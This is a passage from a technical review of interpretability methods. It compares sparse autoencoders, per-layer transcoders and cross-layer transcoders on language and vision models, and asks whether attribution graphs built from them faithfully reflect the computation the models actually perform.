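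In all six combinations of layer and stream that Mazur and colleagues compared, the transcoders were about as accurate as the SAEs at the same L0, or slightly more accurate. Across the transcoders they trained for layers 0 to 15, the final normalised error was much higher for images (4–30%, with 82 to 605 features active per token) than for text (0.1–1.1%, with 23 to 394 active). They compared transcoders with SAEs only on error and sparsity, so their comparison doesn't test the interpretability result of Paulo and colleagues.

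### A model with known units

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which features a dictionary should find. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at once. Its neurons are far easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. Each MLP output is a sum of the vectors that the active neurons write, so these vectors can serve as the features a dictionary should find.

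The researchers trained an SAE on the output of the MLP in layer 2 and a transcoder for the same MLP. Both had 8,192 features, with 8 active on each token. For every neuron, they found the feature whose output direction was closest to the neuron's and took the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error, 1% compared with 3.8% for the SAE.

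The SAE's failure is surprising because its decoder was large enough to include every neuron's output vector. But its encoder receives only the MLP's output, and different neuron activations can produce the same output. Suppose three neurons have output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The output (0.6, 0.8) can come from the third neuron with an activation of 1, or from the first two with activations of 0.6 and 0.8. The SAE must activate the same features in both cases because it receives the same vector. A transcoder receives the MLP's input, which can differ between the two cases.

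This experiment suits transcoders because the MLP was itself wide and sparse. Korznikov and colleagues repeated it with 4 and 16 active features and with two other sparsity rules, so that the transcoder no longer had exactly the form of the MLP. The transcoder still did better than the sparse autoencoder; with 4 active features, for example, their similarities were 0.661 and 0.378, respectively. But the MLP was just as sparse in all of these runs, and the model had only five layers and a stream of 256 dimensions, so the size of the gap may be different in larger, ordinary models.

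### Why do the rankings differ?

*Gemma Scope* (2024) reports the opposite ranking for Gemma 2 2B. At the same L0, transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs on MLP output did. The four comparisons with a shared target are:

| Comparison | Model | Training settings | Measure at equal L0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and 1.4B | Learning rate tuned on transcoders | Model's loss | Transcoders equal or better |
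| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 2B | SAE recipe with two changes for transcoders | Model's loss | SAEs better |
| Mazur and colleagues | FLUX.1[schnell] | Same for both | Reconstruction error | Equal, or transcoders slightly better |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Five-layer Sparse Transformer | Same for both | Reconstruction error, match to neurons | Transcoders better |

In each of the two comparisons that measured the model's loss, the researchers started from one method's training settings, and that method did better. This doesn't prove that tuning caused the difference, but *Gemma Scope* does list training details that help SAEs more than transcoders as a possible explanation. For example, JumpReLU, an activation function with a learned threshold, seemed to improve SAEs more.

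Another possible explanation is the type of MLP. Gemma 2 uses gated MLPs, while GPT-2 small does not. Each neuron in a gated MLP computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. If we ignore the nonlinear function, doubling the input quadruples the neuron's output, but it only doubles the output of an active ReLU feature without a bias. A transcoder may therefore need several features to imitate one neuron, while an SAE on the MLP's output can read the product directly.

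No one has cleanly tested either explanation, which would require tuning both dictionaries separately on the same gated model. Even that test would provide little evidence about interpretability, because an SAE can reconstruct an output more accurately than a transcoder and still have features that are harder to describe. The *Gemma Scope* result is therefore compatible with that of Paulo and colleagues.

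### Are transcoder features neurons?

Shabalin and Piotrowski raise a more basic doubt about what transcoders learn. In 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, which all use gated MLPs, they found that many features read and write along nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In late layers of the Gemma models, these "neuron features" accounted for 58% of all feature activations at 1 billion parameters and 83% at 27 billion.

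These features also best matched how the MLP's output changes when its input changes. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that gives the rate at which each output entry changes with each input entry. In the earlier example, the MLP copied the first entry of its input into the third entry of its output, so its Jacobian has a 1 for that pair of entries and zeros elsewhere. A transcoder feature that computed twice the second entry gave the same output on (2, 1, 0), but its Jacobian has a 2 for the second input entry and third output entry, and zeros elsewhere. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is therefore 0, even though the outputs match exactly on this input.

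This similarity was about 0.3 for a transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. It was about the same for neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for the remaining features alone. The remaining features also varied more when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

This agrees with the Sparse Transformer experiment, where transcoders recovered neurons better than SAEs did. Matching a neuron was clearly a success in that experiment because the neurons were interpretable. In an ordinary model, a match shows that the feature is close to the MLP's computation, but the feature could also have several meanings, as the neuron does.

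Transcoder features seem to remove some of those meanings. At layer 22, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when only the strongest activations were compared, but less interpretable over the whole range. Part of a transcoder's advantage over neurons may therefore come from ignoring weak activations.

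Transcoders also have features for concepts that no single neuron represents. The researchers looked for transcoder features and neurons that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature for a phrase was really active on that phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. It is less clear that the model itself uses these phrases as units.

Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that SAEs on MLP output might be a more promising basis for attribution graphs, partly because these SAEs learn fewer neuron features. The researchers didn't test this, and their main experiments compare transcoders with neurons. Attribution with such SAEs would also have to pass through the original neurons, with slopes that depend on the prompt.

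### What does attribution add?

Even if SAE and transcoder features were equally interpretable, transcoders would have an advantage for tracing a computation through MLPs, because the edges between their features have fixed weights. But those weights describe the transcoder, and a Jacobian similarity of 0.3 suggests that the transcoder can respond quite differently from the MLP to changes in the input.

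*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to keep the original MLP. The method trains one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, with a loss term that favours few connections between their features. A feature in the output then depends on only a few features in the input. These connections are slopes of the real MLP, so they don't depend on how well a transcoder approximates it, but they can still change from prompt to prompt.

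Mazur and colleagues tested whether attribution helps in practice. FLUX tends to draw some objects in their usual red even when the prompt asks for another colour, as in "a white stop sign". They suppressed a feature for red and three other features. They chose those three either from an attribution graph or by a simpler rule, which was to take the features most often active together with the red one. That rule needs only activations, so it could also be used with an SAE.

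The requested colour appeared in 82.1% of images with the graph's features and 76.7% with the simpler rule's (240 images per method), a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images against 21.7%. The difference in colour success was larger on a related model, FLUX.1[dev]. Among images that were red before the intervention, a vision-language model judged that the requested colour appeared in 81.9% with the graph's features and 62.7% with the simpler rule's. All of these features came from transcoders, so the experiment measures how much it helps to choose features from a graph, not whether transcoders give better features than SAEs.

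## What changes when one feature can write to many layers?

The transcoders compared so far each cover one layer. If a model keeps the same information active over ten layers, each of the ten transcoders needs its own feature for it, and all ten features can appear in an attribution graph. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use a single feature instead, because its features also write to later layers. This makes CLT graphs shorter, which is the main argument for CLTs. It is also the main reason to doubt them, because a shorter graph may leave out steps that the model takes.

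### Why models amplify a feature over several layers

In many models, the length of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues found this in their 18-layer model, and Heimersheim and Turner had earlier observed it in GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. Heimersheim and Turner suggested that the growth makes room for new information, because a layer can write at a larger scale instead of erasing old information by writing its negative. Normalization then divides everything by the length of the stream, which shrinks the old information. The model has to amplify any older information it still needs.

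Suppose the MLP in layer 1 writes a "Copenhagen" vector of length 2, and the stream has a length of 10 after layer 1, 20 after layer 2 and 40 after layer 3. After normalization, the vector has a length of 2/10 = 0.2 after layer 1, but if no later layer amplifies it, this falls to 2/40 = 0.05 after layer 3. To keep it at 0.2, the MLP in layer 2 has to add another 2 in the same direction, and the MLP in layer 3 has to add 4.

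PLTs need three features to reproduce this, one in each layer. Call them F1, F2 and F3. The output reads a total of 8, of which 2 comes from F1, 2 from F2 and 4 from F3. F3 in turn gets half its input from F1 and half from F2. If F1 gets all its input from the token's embedding, the graph has four paths:

| Path | Edges | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding → F1 → output | 2 | 0.25 |
| Embedding → F1 → F2 → output | 3 | 0.25 |
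| Embedding → F1 → F3 → output | 3 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Embedding → F1 → F2 → F3 → output | 4 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The average path length is 3. A CLT can produce the same three MLP outputs with one feature in layer 1 that writes 2, 2 and 4 into them. Its graph has a single path with two edges, and a researcher has one feature to label instead of three.

Ameisen and colleagues found that some of their CLT features wrote mainly to one or a few layers, others wrote strongly all the way to the last layer, and most were somewhere in between.

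### The comparison on an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on this model, each with 10 million features in total across all layers. They also built graphs from the model's own neurons. Because strongly active neurons are easier to interpret than weakly active ones, the researchers set every neuron with activation below a threshold to zero. For the graphs, they chose the threshold at which neurons scored about as well on automated interpretability as the features of their smallest dictionaries.

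They evaluated the graphs on 260 short passages from a public text collection. As in their test of the replacement model, they used only tokens that the model predicted correctly but without high confidence. In one passage, for example, "coupled" follows "the optical fiber 104 is optically". The CLT did better than the PLTs on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability, and both did much better than the neurons. Changing from PLTs to a CLT also improved the graph scores more than any other change to the method, including using larger dictionaries.

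The figures that readers are most likely to remember from this comparison are not averages over the 260 passages, which Ameisen and colleagues show only in plots. Most of them describe single pairs of example graphs:

| Measure | CLT | PLTs | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | One analogy about capital cities |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | One prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", after pruning |
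| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | The same two pruned graphs |
| Replacement model's top token matches the original's | About 50% | Lower | A random sample of passages |

The example graphs may not be typical. Ameisen and colleagues chose some examples for their especially high or low scores, although they describe the graphs behind the replacement and completeness scores as representative. The averages also favour the CLT, but the size of the gap in the table applies only to these prompts.

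Only the 50% figure is an average. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the test excluded tokens that are easy for the model to predict.

### Why the replacement score improves more than completeness

In the table, completeness is almost the same for both types of dictionary, but the replacement score is much higher for the CLT. The difference in path length can explain this, because errors compound along a path in the replacement score but not in completeness. If every node in the "Copenhagen" graphs took 10% of its input from errors, completeness would be 0.9 for both graphs, but the replacement score would be 0.81 for the CLT and about 0.73 for the PLTs.

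The same reasoning roughly fits the real figures. If every node had the same share of errors, a completeness of 0.80 would give a replacement score of 0.61 for paths with about 2.2 edges, and a completeness of 0.78 would give 0.37 for paths with 4 edges. These lengths are close to the 2.3 and 3.7 in the table, although those come from a different prompt. Raising completeness to 0.80 on the 4-edge paths would raise the score only to 0.41. On this estimate, nearly all of the gap comes from path length rather than better reconstruction at each step.

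A higher replacement score for the CLT is therefore hard to interpret. If the extra PLT features only repeat one another, merging them is a real improvement, because errors have fewer chances to interrupt the explanation. But the score also rises if the CLT merges steps that are distinct in the model.

### The Copenhagen example

The capital-city analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark", illustrates both possibilities. In the PLT graph, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, the only Copenhagen features were in layer 1, and they wrote directly to the later layers.

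The CLT graph is easier to read and also less vulnerable to gaps. If one of the PLTs has no Copenhagen feature, the next feature in the chain receives that input from an error node, and the researcher can't trace it any further back. If each of seven features in a chain had a 95% chance of being in its dictionary, all seven would be present only about 70% of the time. Direct edges between more distant features can bridge some gaps, but the researcher still loses part of the explanation.

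In the PLT graph, but not in the CLT graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features in successive layers reinforced each other.

This can happen without any reconstruction error, as in the following invented model. Layer 1 writes 2 units of "Copenhagen". Layer 2 reads them and writes 2 units of "Denmark". Layer 3 adds half a unit of "Copenhagen" for each unit of "Denmark" it reads, so "Copenhagen" ends at 3. PLTs would represent this as a chain from Copenhagen to Denmark and back to Copenhagen. In a CLT, the layer-1 Copenhagen feature can write "Denmark" into layer 2's output and the extra "Copenhagen" into layer 3's output, which reconstructs both outputs exactly.

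The difference appears if a researcher removes "Denmark" after layer 2. In the model, "Copenhagen" then falls from 3 to 2, because layer 3 no longer receives "Denmark" as input. The CLT still predicts 3, because its Copenhagen feature adds layer 3's contribution directly, without going through "Denmark".

A CLT also changes the causal structure when a model only amplifies something, but the reader misses little in that case because all the merged steps would have the same label. Here the CLT graph leaves out a step with a different label. The PLT graph isn't necessarily right, since PLTs are approximations too and the loop could be an artifact. Ameisen and colleagues say the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful to the extent that the model really contains this loop.

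### What does a CLT cost?

A CLT has more parameters than a PLT with the same number of features. In the 18-layer model's CLT, each feature has one encoder vector and an average of nine decoder vectors, whereas a PLT feature has one of each. With 10 million features each, the CLT therefore had about five times as many parameters as the PLT, which could explain part of its advantage.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two using equal training compute. CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others, because they needed far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. Their advantage was smaller than with equal numbers of features, but this comparison is fairer. CLTs could still improve, because the researchers computed the decoder step for all features, including inactive ones. Skipping those would save more computation in a CLT, where the decoders account for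 most of it.

They estimate the following costs for CLTs on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, assuming that the hardware runs at half its theoretical speed:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Hours on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | About 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | About 3,844 |

The second run takes about 18 times as much compute. More features and tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the rest comes from the model's greater depth and width.

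CLTs are also harder to train. A researcher can train PLTs one layer at a time but must train all of a CLT's layers together. GPUs training a CLT together also have to exchange much more data, because every feature contributes to the output of many layers. The size of the finished dictionaries is also inconvenient. According to Hanna and colleagues, a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so their software keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed.

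Researchers only have to train a CLT once and can then use it for any number of graphs. Ameisen and colleagues consider the training worthwhile for that reason, but they also expect PLTs, and even neurons, to give useful results.

### Results from other models

The most direct follow-up is *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. They trained both types of dictionary on GPT-2 small with roughly equal numbers of parameters. The PLTs had 131,072 features per layer and the CLT had 32,768. A PLT feature has two vectors, while a CLT feature has 7.5 on average across GPT-2 small's 12 layers, so the CLT has about 6% fewer parameters in total.

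Over 260 prompts, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs at the same sparsity when at most a few hundred features were active per token. The researchers describe the PLTs as "not dramatically worse". CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. These results are good evidence that the advantage doesn't come only from extra parameters or from one particular model. They aren't fully independent of the original comparison, though, because several of the same researchers worked on both.

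The review also tested whether designs that need less compute could match a CLT. Skip transcoders were a candidate because their linear path gives features something like extra decoders. If a layer-1 feature writes $d$, the skip matrix in layer 2 adds $W_{\text{skip}}d$ to that layer's output, just as a second decoder vector would. Skip transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs better than ordinary PLTs, but their replacement scores were no better on GPT-2 and fell between those of PLTs and CLTs on Llama 3.2 1B.

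The researchers' explanation is that the skip path carries earlier errors forward along with the features. Suppose it passes on 4 units that came from features and 1 that came from an earlier error. All 5 help reconstruction, but only the 4 from features count toward the replacement score.

Another design, the incremental CLT, saves memory by sharing decoders. All features with the same index write along the same direction in a given layer, whichever layer they read from. For example, feature 7 of layer 1 and feature 7 of layer 2 write along the same direction in layer 3. This reduces the number of decoder matrices to one per layer. Incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters, and adding a skip path brought them close to ordinary CLTs.

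It is still unclear why writing to many layers helps. Lindsey and colleagues consider the possibility that MLPs are partly linear and that the additional decoders reproduce this linear part. But a skip path should also be able to reproduce it, and adding only a skip path helped less.

Two other projects show that researchers outside Anthropic can train usable CLTs, though neither provides much evidence on whether CLTs are better than PLTs. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library for training CLTs. Their CLT for Llama 3.2 1B has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in all, and training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. They rounded and compressed the model's activations, which reduced the storage needed for this run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Once few enough features are active, the software also skips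 the inactive ones in the decoder step.

Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain about 70–80% of the variance and have replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. They compare these results with those of earlier CLTs but not with those of PLTs trained the same way.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* used a CLT to study the year-completion task described earlier, again in GPT-2, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Lindsey and colleagues report that one feature was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and that it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Other features promoted large numbers whatever the first year was. Another promoted even endings after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The mechanism looked somewhat different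 from the one described in earlier research on GPT-2, partly because many of the features were active on so few years. Lindsey and colleagues think this narrowness probably comes from training transcoders to be sparse, so it may not reflect how GPT-2 itself divides up the task.

### Vision transformers

The advantage doesn't appear in every model. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained CLTs and PLTs on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The encoder splits an image into patches, turns each patch into a token, and adds a class token that collects information about the whole image. CLIP classifies an image by picking the class name whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding.

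The researchers replaced the MLPs in a 12-layer version of this model and measured its accuracy on three sets of images. Both dictionaries kept the 128 most active features per token in each layer. When the replacement applied to all tokens, they got the following accuracies, in per cent:

| Images | Original | Last five layers: PLTs | Last five layers: CLT | All layers: PLTs | All layers: CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
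| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.10 | 62.08 | 53.89 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 42.96 | 43.10 | 39.54 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.02 | 80.44 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only the last five layers, the CLT was slightly ahead, but the PLTs were ahead on all three sets when they replaced every layer. When they replaced the MLP outputs for the class token alone, the CLT was ahead in 11 of 12 comparisons, but never by more than half a percentage point. They conclude that the CLT and PLTs behave very similarly.

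Their other measurements suggest a possible reason. For each layer $j$, they calculated how much of the CLT's reconstruction came from features in each earlier layer $i$. If $c_{i\to j}$ is what layer $i$'s features write into that reconstruction, the score for a token is

$$C_{i\to j} = \frac{c_{i\to j}\cdot \hat{m}^{(j)}}{\|\hat{m}^{(j)}\|^2}.$$

For example, if two layers contribute (2, 0) and (1, 1), the reconstruction is (3, 1) and its squared length is 10. The layers' scores are 6/10 and 4/10. Scores calculated this way always add up to 1.

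Most of each patch reconstruction came from features in the same layer, while the class token's reconstructions came from features in many layers. A CLT has little to merge if most features matter only in their own layer, so it may offer no advantage on patches. This reasoning would also fit its small advantage on the class token. But replacing the class token's MLP outputs hardly affected accuracy with either dictionary, so these results can't show much of a difference between the two.

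Chatzoudis and colleagues tested the scores by removing parts of the last layer's reconstruction. On ImageNet-100, removing the contribution with the highest score lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four highest made no difference. But on CIFAR-100, keeping only four contributions lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the highest one. These tests show which parts of the CLT's sum matter for classification, but not whether the original model computed those parts in the same layers, because its last MLP reads only the stream that reaches it.

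The experiment also didn't measure path lengths or replacement scores, so it doesn't show whether CLT graphs would be easier to read in a vision model. It contradicts the language results only on how well the dictionaries replace MLPs.

### Why scores from different models can't be ranked together

CLT-Forge's replacement score of 0.8 is higher than the 0.61 in the table for the 18-layer model, but this doesn't mean its CLTs are better. The 0.61 comes from a single pruned graph, and pruning lowers the score by turning features into errors. The prompts also differ, and errors accumulate less on a prompt that needs fewer steps. They can accumulate more in a deeper model, where paths can be longer.

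The replacement score also depends on smaller choices, such as which errors it counts. In GPT-2, the residual stream vector at the first token is much longer than at other tokens. If it were 100 times as long, a 1% error on it would be as long as another token's entire vector, so errors on the first token could dominate the score. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put an extra end-of-text marker before each GPT-2 prompt and left it out of the attribution. Suppose a graph has 5 units of influence from embeddings, 3 from errors on the first token and 2 from other errors. With the same dictionary, its replacement score is 5/10 = 0.5 if the first token's errors are counted and 5/7, or about 0.71, if they are not.

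Pruned features can be counted as errors in more than one way. Lindsey and colleagues add a pruned feature's contribution to the existing error node for the same layer and token before they take absolute values. If two pruned features share an error node that previously contributed nothing, and they contribute 5 and −4 to the same target, the error is 1. Counting each pruned feature as a separate error would give 9.

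These choices do less harm when researchers compare CLTs and PLTs on the same model and prompts with the same pruning, because the choices then apply to both. But short paths still raise the replacement score, whether or not the model uses them.

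## Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps that the model takes?

In the Copenhagen example, the CLT graph may have left out a "Denmark" step, but nobody knows whether the model takes that step. Lange and colleagues avoided this problem in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) by building a small network whose steps they knew. A CLT trained on this network reproduced its outputs perfectly but skipped one of the network's two steps. They argue that the usual training loss encourages such shortcuts, and looked for signs of them in two language models.

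### A network with two known steps

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. It has two MLPs and no attention, and Lange and colleagues set the weights by hand. The first MLP has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If they are the same, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second MLP has one neuron,

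$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| +1, −1, +1, +1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The answer is true for four of the 16 possible inputs. The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs, and PLTs for comparison. Both types reconstructed the two MLP outputs perfectly. The PLT for the second MLP read only e, f, g and h and was active only when the answer was true, so it kept the second step.

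With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features in the second layer on any input. Eight features in the first layer formed a lookup table from inputs to outputs. Four of them each detected one of the four true inputs and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected that one of the pairs matched and set that pair's intermediate values to zero.

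A simplified version shows how a lookup table can replace the second step. The feature

$$T = \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

has an activation of 1 on (+1, −1, +1, −1) and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Four such features, one for each true input, reproduce i on all 16. But they compute a different function. On the input (2, −1, 1, 1), which never occurs in training, e is 2 and i is 1, while all four lookup features are inactive.

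An attribution graph for the CLT would connect the inputs directly to the answer, even though the network's answer depends on the intermediate values. Erasing these values before they reach the second MLP would change i from 1 to 0, but the CLT would still predict 1.

### Why the loss favours the shortcut

A wide network with one hidden layer can approximate a deeper network, but it often needs many more units. Suppose the task has n pairs of inputs and the answer is true only if the two inputs in each pair differ. The two-step circuit needs 2n + 1 neurons, whereas the lookup table needs 2ⁿ features for the final answer alone. For ten pairs, that is 21 neurons against 1,024 features. This should make a CLT less likely to learn the lookup table.

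However, the sparsity penalty applies only to active features. At most one of the 1,024 features would be active at a time, so the penalty would stay small if the dictionary had room for all of them. Real dictionaries have limited room, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be impractical for a real language model's computations.

Writing to additional layers also adds little to the standard CLT penalty, because the penalty uses the length of a feature's joined decoder vectors instead of the sum of their lengths. The next table compares the two measures for features with an activation of 1 that write a vector of length 1 to each of their layers. Nine such vectors have a joined length of √9 = 3. The tanh rows use the loss from Ameisen and colleagues, with both constants set to 1.

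| Penalty based on | One feature writing to nine layers | Nine features writing to one layer each |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the joined vectors | 3 | 9 |
| Sum of the lengths | 9 | 9 |
| tanh of the joined length | 0.995 | 6.85 |
| tanh of the sum | 1.00 | 6.85 |
| Number of active features | 1 | 9 |

Lange and colleagues base their argument on the first two rows. When the penalty depends on the joined length, the penalty for one feature is a third of the penalty for nine. They also point out that TopK limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't penalize extra decoder vectors.

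If the reconstruction is equally good, the loss is the same whether the nine vectors repeat one piece of information or write the results of nine different steps.

### One step spread over layers, or several steps?

Lindsey and colleagues explain in their work on crosscoders why one feature might reasonably cover several layers. Two consecutive layers both add to the residual stream, so they are almost parallel branches, except that the second also receives the output of the first. If a model has more layers than a computation needs, it could split a single step between two layers, which they call cross-layer superposition.

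For example, two MLPs might both detect "Copenhagen" from the token's embedding and each add one unit of the same vector. The second doesn't depend on the first's output, so a CLT feature that writes one unit into each layer describes the computation correctly. In the Boolean network, the second MLP depends on the values the first computed, so a correct description has two steps.

Lange and colleagues suggest comparing the directions of the two layers' outputs. If these are nearly perpendicular, they argue, the first layer must be computing a separate intermediate feature. This works in the Boolean network, where every value has its own direction, but it's less reliable in a language model. Lindsey and colleagues looked at features that appeared in both the input and the output of one MLP. A feature's input and output directions were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was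 fairly low and varied a lot between features. They concluded that MLPs seem to pass many features on without a nonlinear change but along a different direction. Two nearly perpendicular directions could therefore represent the same information. A more direct test, covered in the next section, is to block what the second layer receives from the first.

When Lindsey and colleagues proposed crosscoders for simplifying circuits, they warned that the resulting causal description would probably differ from the model's.

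### Early features in GPT-2 small

If CLTs move work into early features, more features should be active in the first layers than in later ones. Lange and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 features per layer and an L0 of about 12 to 15 per layer. They trained the PLTs jointly, with one loss summed over all layers, so joint training alone can't explain a difference between the CLT and the PLTs.

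The CLT had a much higher L0 in the first layer than in later ones, often more than three times as high, while the PLTs had a similar L0 in every layer. This fits the prediction, but a CLT that skipped nothing could show the same pattern. Suppose 12 features are present from the first layer onwards, each later layer computes one new feature, and every MLP amplifies all the features present. The PLTs would have 12 active features in the first layer, 13 in the second and 23 in the twelfth. A CLT that included every step would need 12 in the first layer and only one in each later layer, because it doesn't have to repeat the old ones.

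The concentration in the first layer also doesn't occur in every CLT. In the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, L0 peaked in layer 16 of 36, both with JumpReLU and with a TopK budget shared across layers. Their JumpReLU penalty depends only on the number of active features, so it didn't discourage extra decoder vectors. If that were enough to move most features into the first layer, the JumpReLU CLT should have shown the effect clearly. Early layers did get more features under the shared TopK budget than their reconstruction error would suggest, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to how little the training setup discourages writing to later layers.

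### Where attribution goes in Gemma 2 2B

Lange and colleagues then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. They used three kinds of text: memorised passages, prompts they had written themselves, and ordinary sentences from the internet. For each layer, they measured how much of the contribution to the most likely next token came from features in that layer or earlier ones, counting only positive edges. If $E_l$ is the set of positive edges from layer $l$'s features and $w_e$ is the strength of edge $e$, the share up to layer $n$ is

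$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{l \le n}\sum_{e \in E_l} w_e}{\sum_{l}\sum_{e \in E_l} w_e}.$$

With PLTs, the share grew roughly in proportion to depth. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

This measure also can't separate skipped steps from merged repetition, because an edge from a CLT feature includes everything the feature writes into later layers. In the earlier Copenhagen example, three PLT features contributed 2, 2 and 4 units to the output. If we counted only the edges into the output, the PLT share would rise from 25% to 50% to 100% over the three layers. The CLT share would be 100% from the first layer, because one feature writes all 8 units, even if the later layers only amplified "Copenhagen".

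The CLT and PLTs in this comparison also differ in more than architecture. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* lists the CLT as an August 2025 release by Hanna and Piotrowski, and Gemma Scope, which supplied the PLTs, as a July 2024 release by Google DeepMind. The Gemma Scope transcoders vary in sparsity across layers. In *Variation of average L0 across layers*, the Hugging Face user sjgerstner listed the average L0 of the sparsest transcoder for each layer. It was between 49 and 95 in layers 0 to 10, then dropped to between 5 and 15 in layers 11 to 22. If Lange and colleagues used these versions, the higher L0 in early layers might be expected to shift attribution towards those layers, which is the opposite of what they found for PLTs. The uneven sparsity doesn't obviously explain their result, but it makes the effect of architecture harder to isolate.

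The number of prompts is also inconsistent, since it is 60 in the description of the experiment but 45 in the plot's caption. The difference between the two curves is large enough that this probably doesn't matter much. The larger problem is that nobody knows what the correct curve for Gemma would look like.

### The MIT licence

The most specific evidence is a case where the two dictionaries suggest different explanations. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Given the text up to "or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with almost complete certainty. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model only retrieves a memorised word or also uses general knowledge of grammar.

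In the PLT graph, two important groups of late features together single out "sell". One promotes forms of that word, including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs, including "edit", "build" and "bake". The verb features receive input from the verbs in the list and from features for legal and software text. The "sell" features receive input from features for the "and/or" construction and for software licences, and directly from words specific to this licence. On this account, the model uses general mechanisms, and memorisation only adjusts their result.

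The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and one that is active on every comma in the licence's verb list. But both connect mostly to features in the first two layers, which either identify individual tokens or are active on almost any text. The researchers found no equivalent of the verb features in this graph. Someone reading only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the answer without using general grammar.

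To check whether the verb features were specific to the licence, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the 20 lists and on none of the controls. Steering them in the negative direction made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". On an invented licence with a similar list, the same steering shifted the predictions to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

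These tests show that the features aren't tied to the MIT licence, although they missed nine of the 20 lists. The steering is weaker evidence about the computation. The two steered features are in layer 22 and layer 25, the model's last layer. Changing a vector so close to the output can change the form of a verb even if the model normally chooses that form in some other way. The result confirms what the features promote, but it doesn't show that the model uses them as a step on this prompt.

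The graphs may disagree because the CLT is right about memorisation and the PLTs have added steps that the model doesn't take. Lange and colleagues accept this possibility, since they can't check either account against the true circuit. Another possible explanation is that the CLT happens to lack one feature, as any dictionary of limited size can. Lange replied to this objection in an online discussion that missing features in the middle layers are exactly the problem, because the sparsity loss encourages the CLT to leave them out. One case can't show whether the loss was responsible, though, and Lange said the team was working on more cases.

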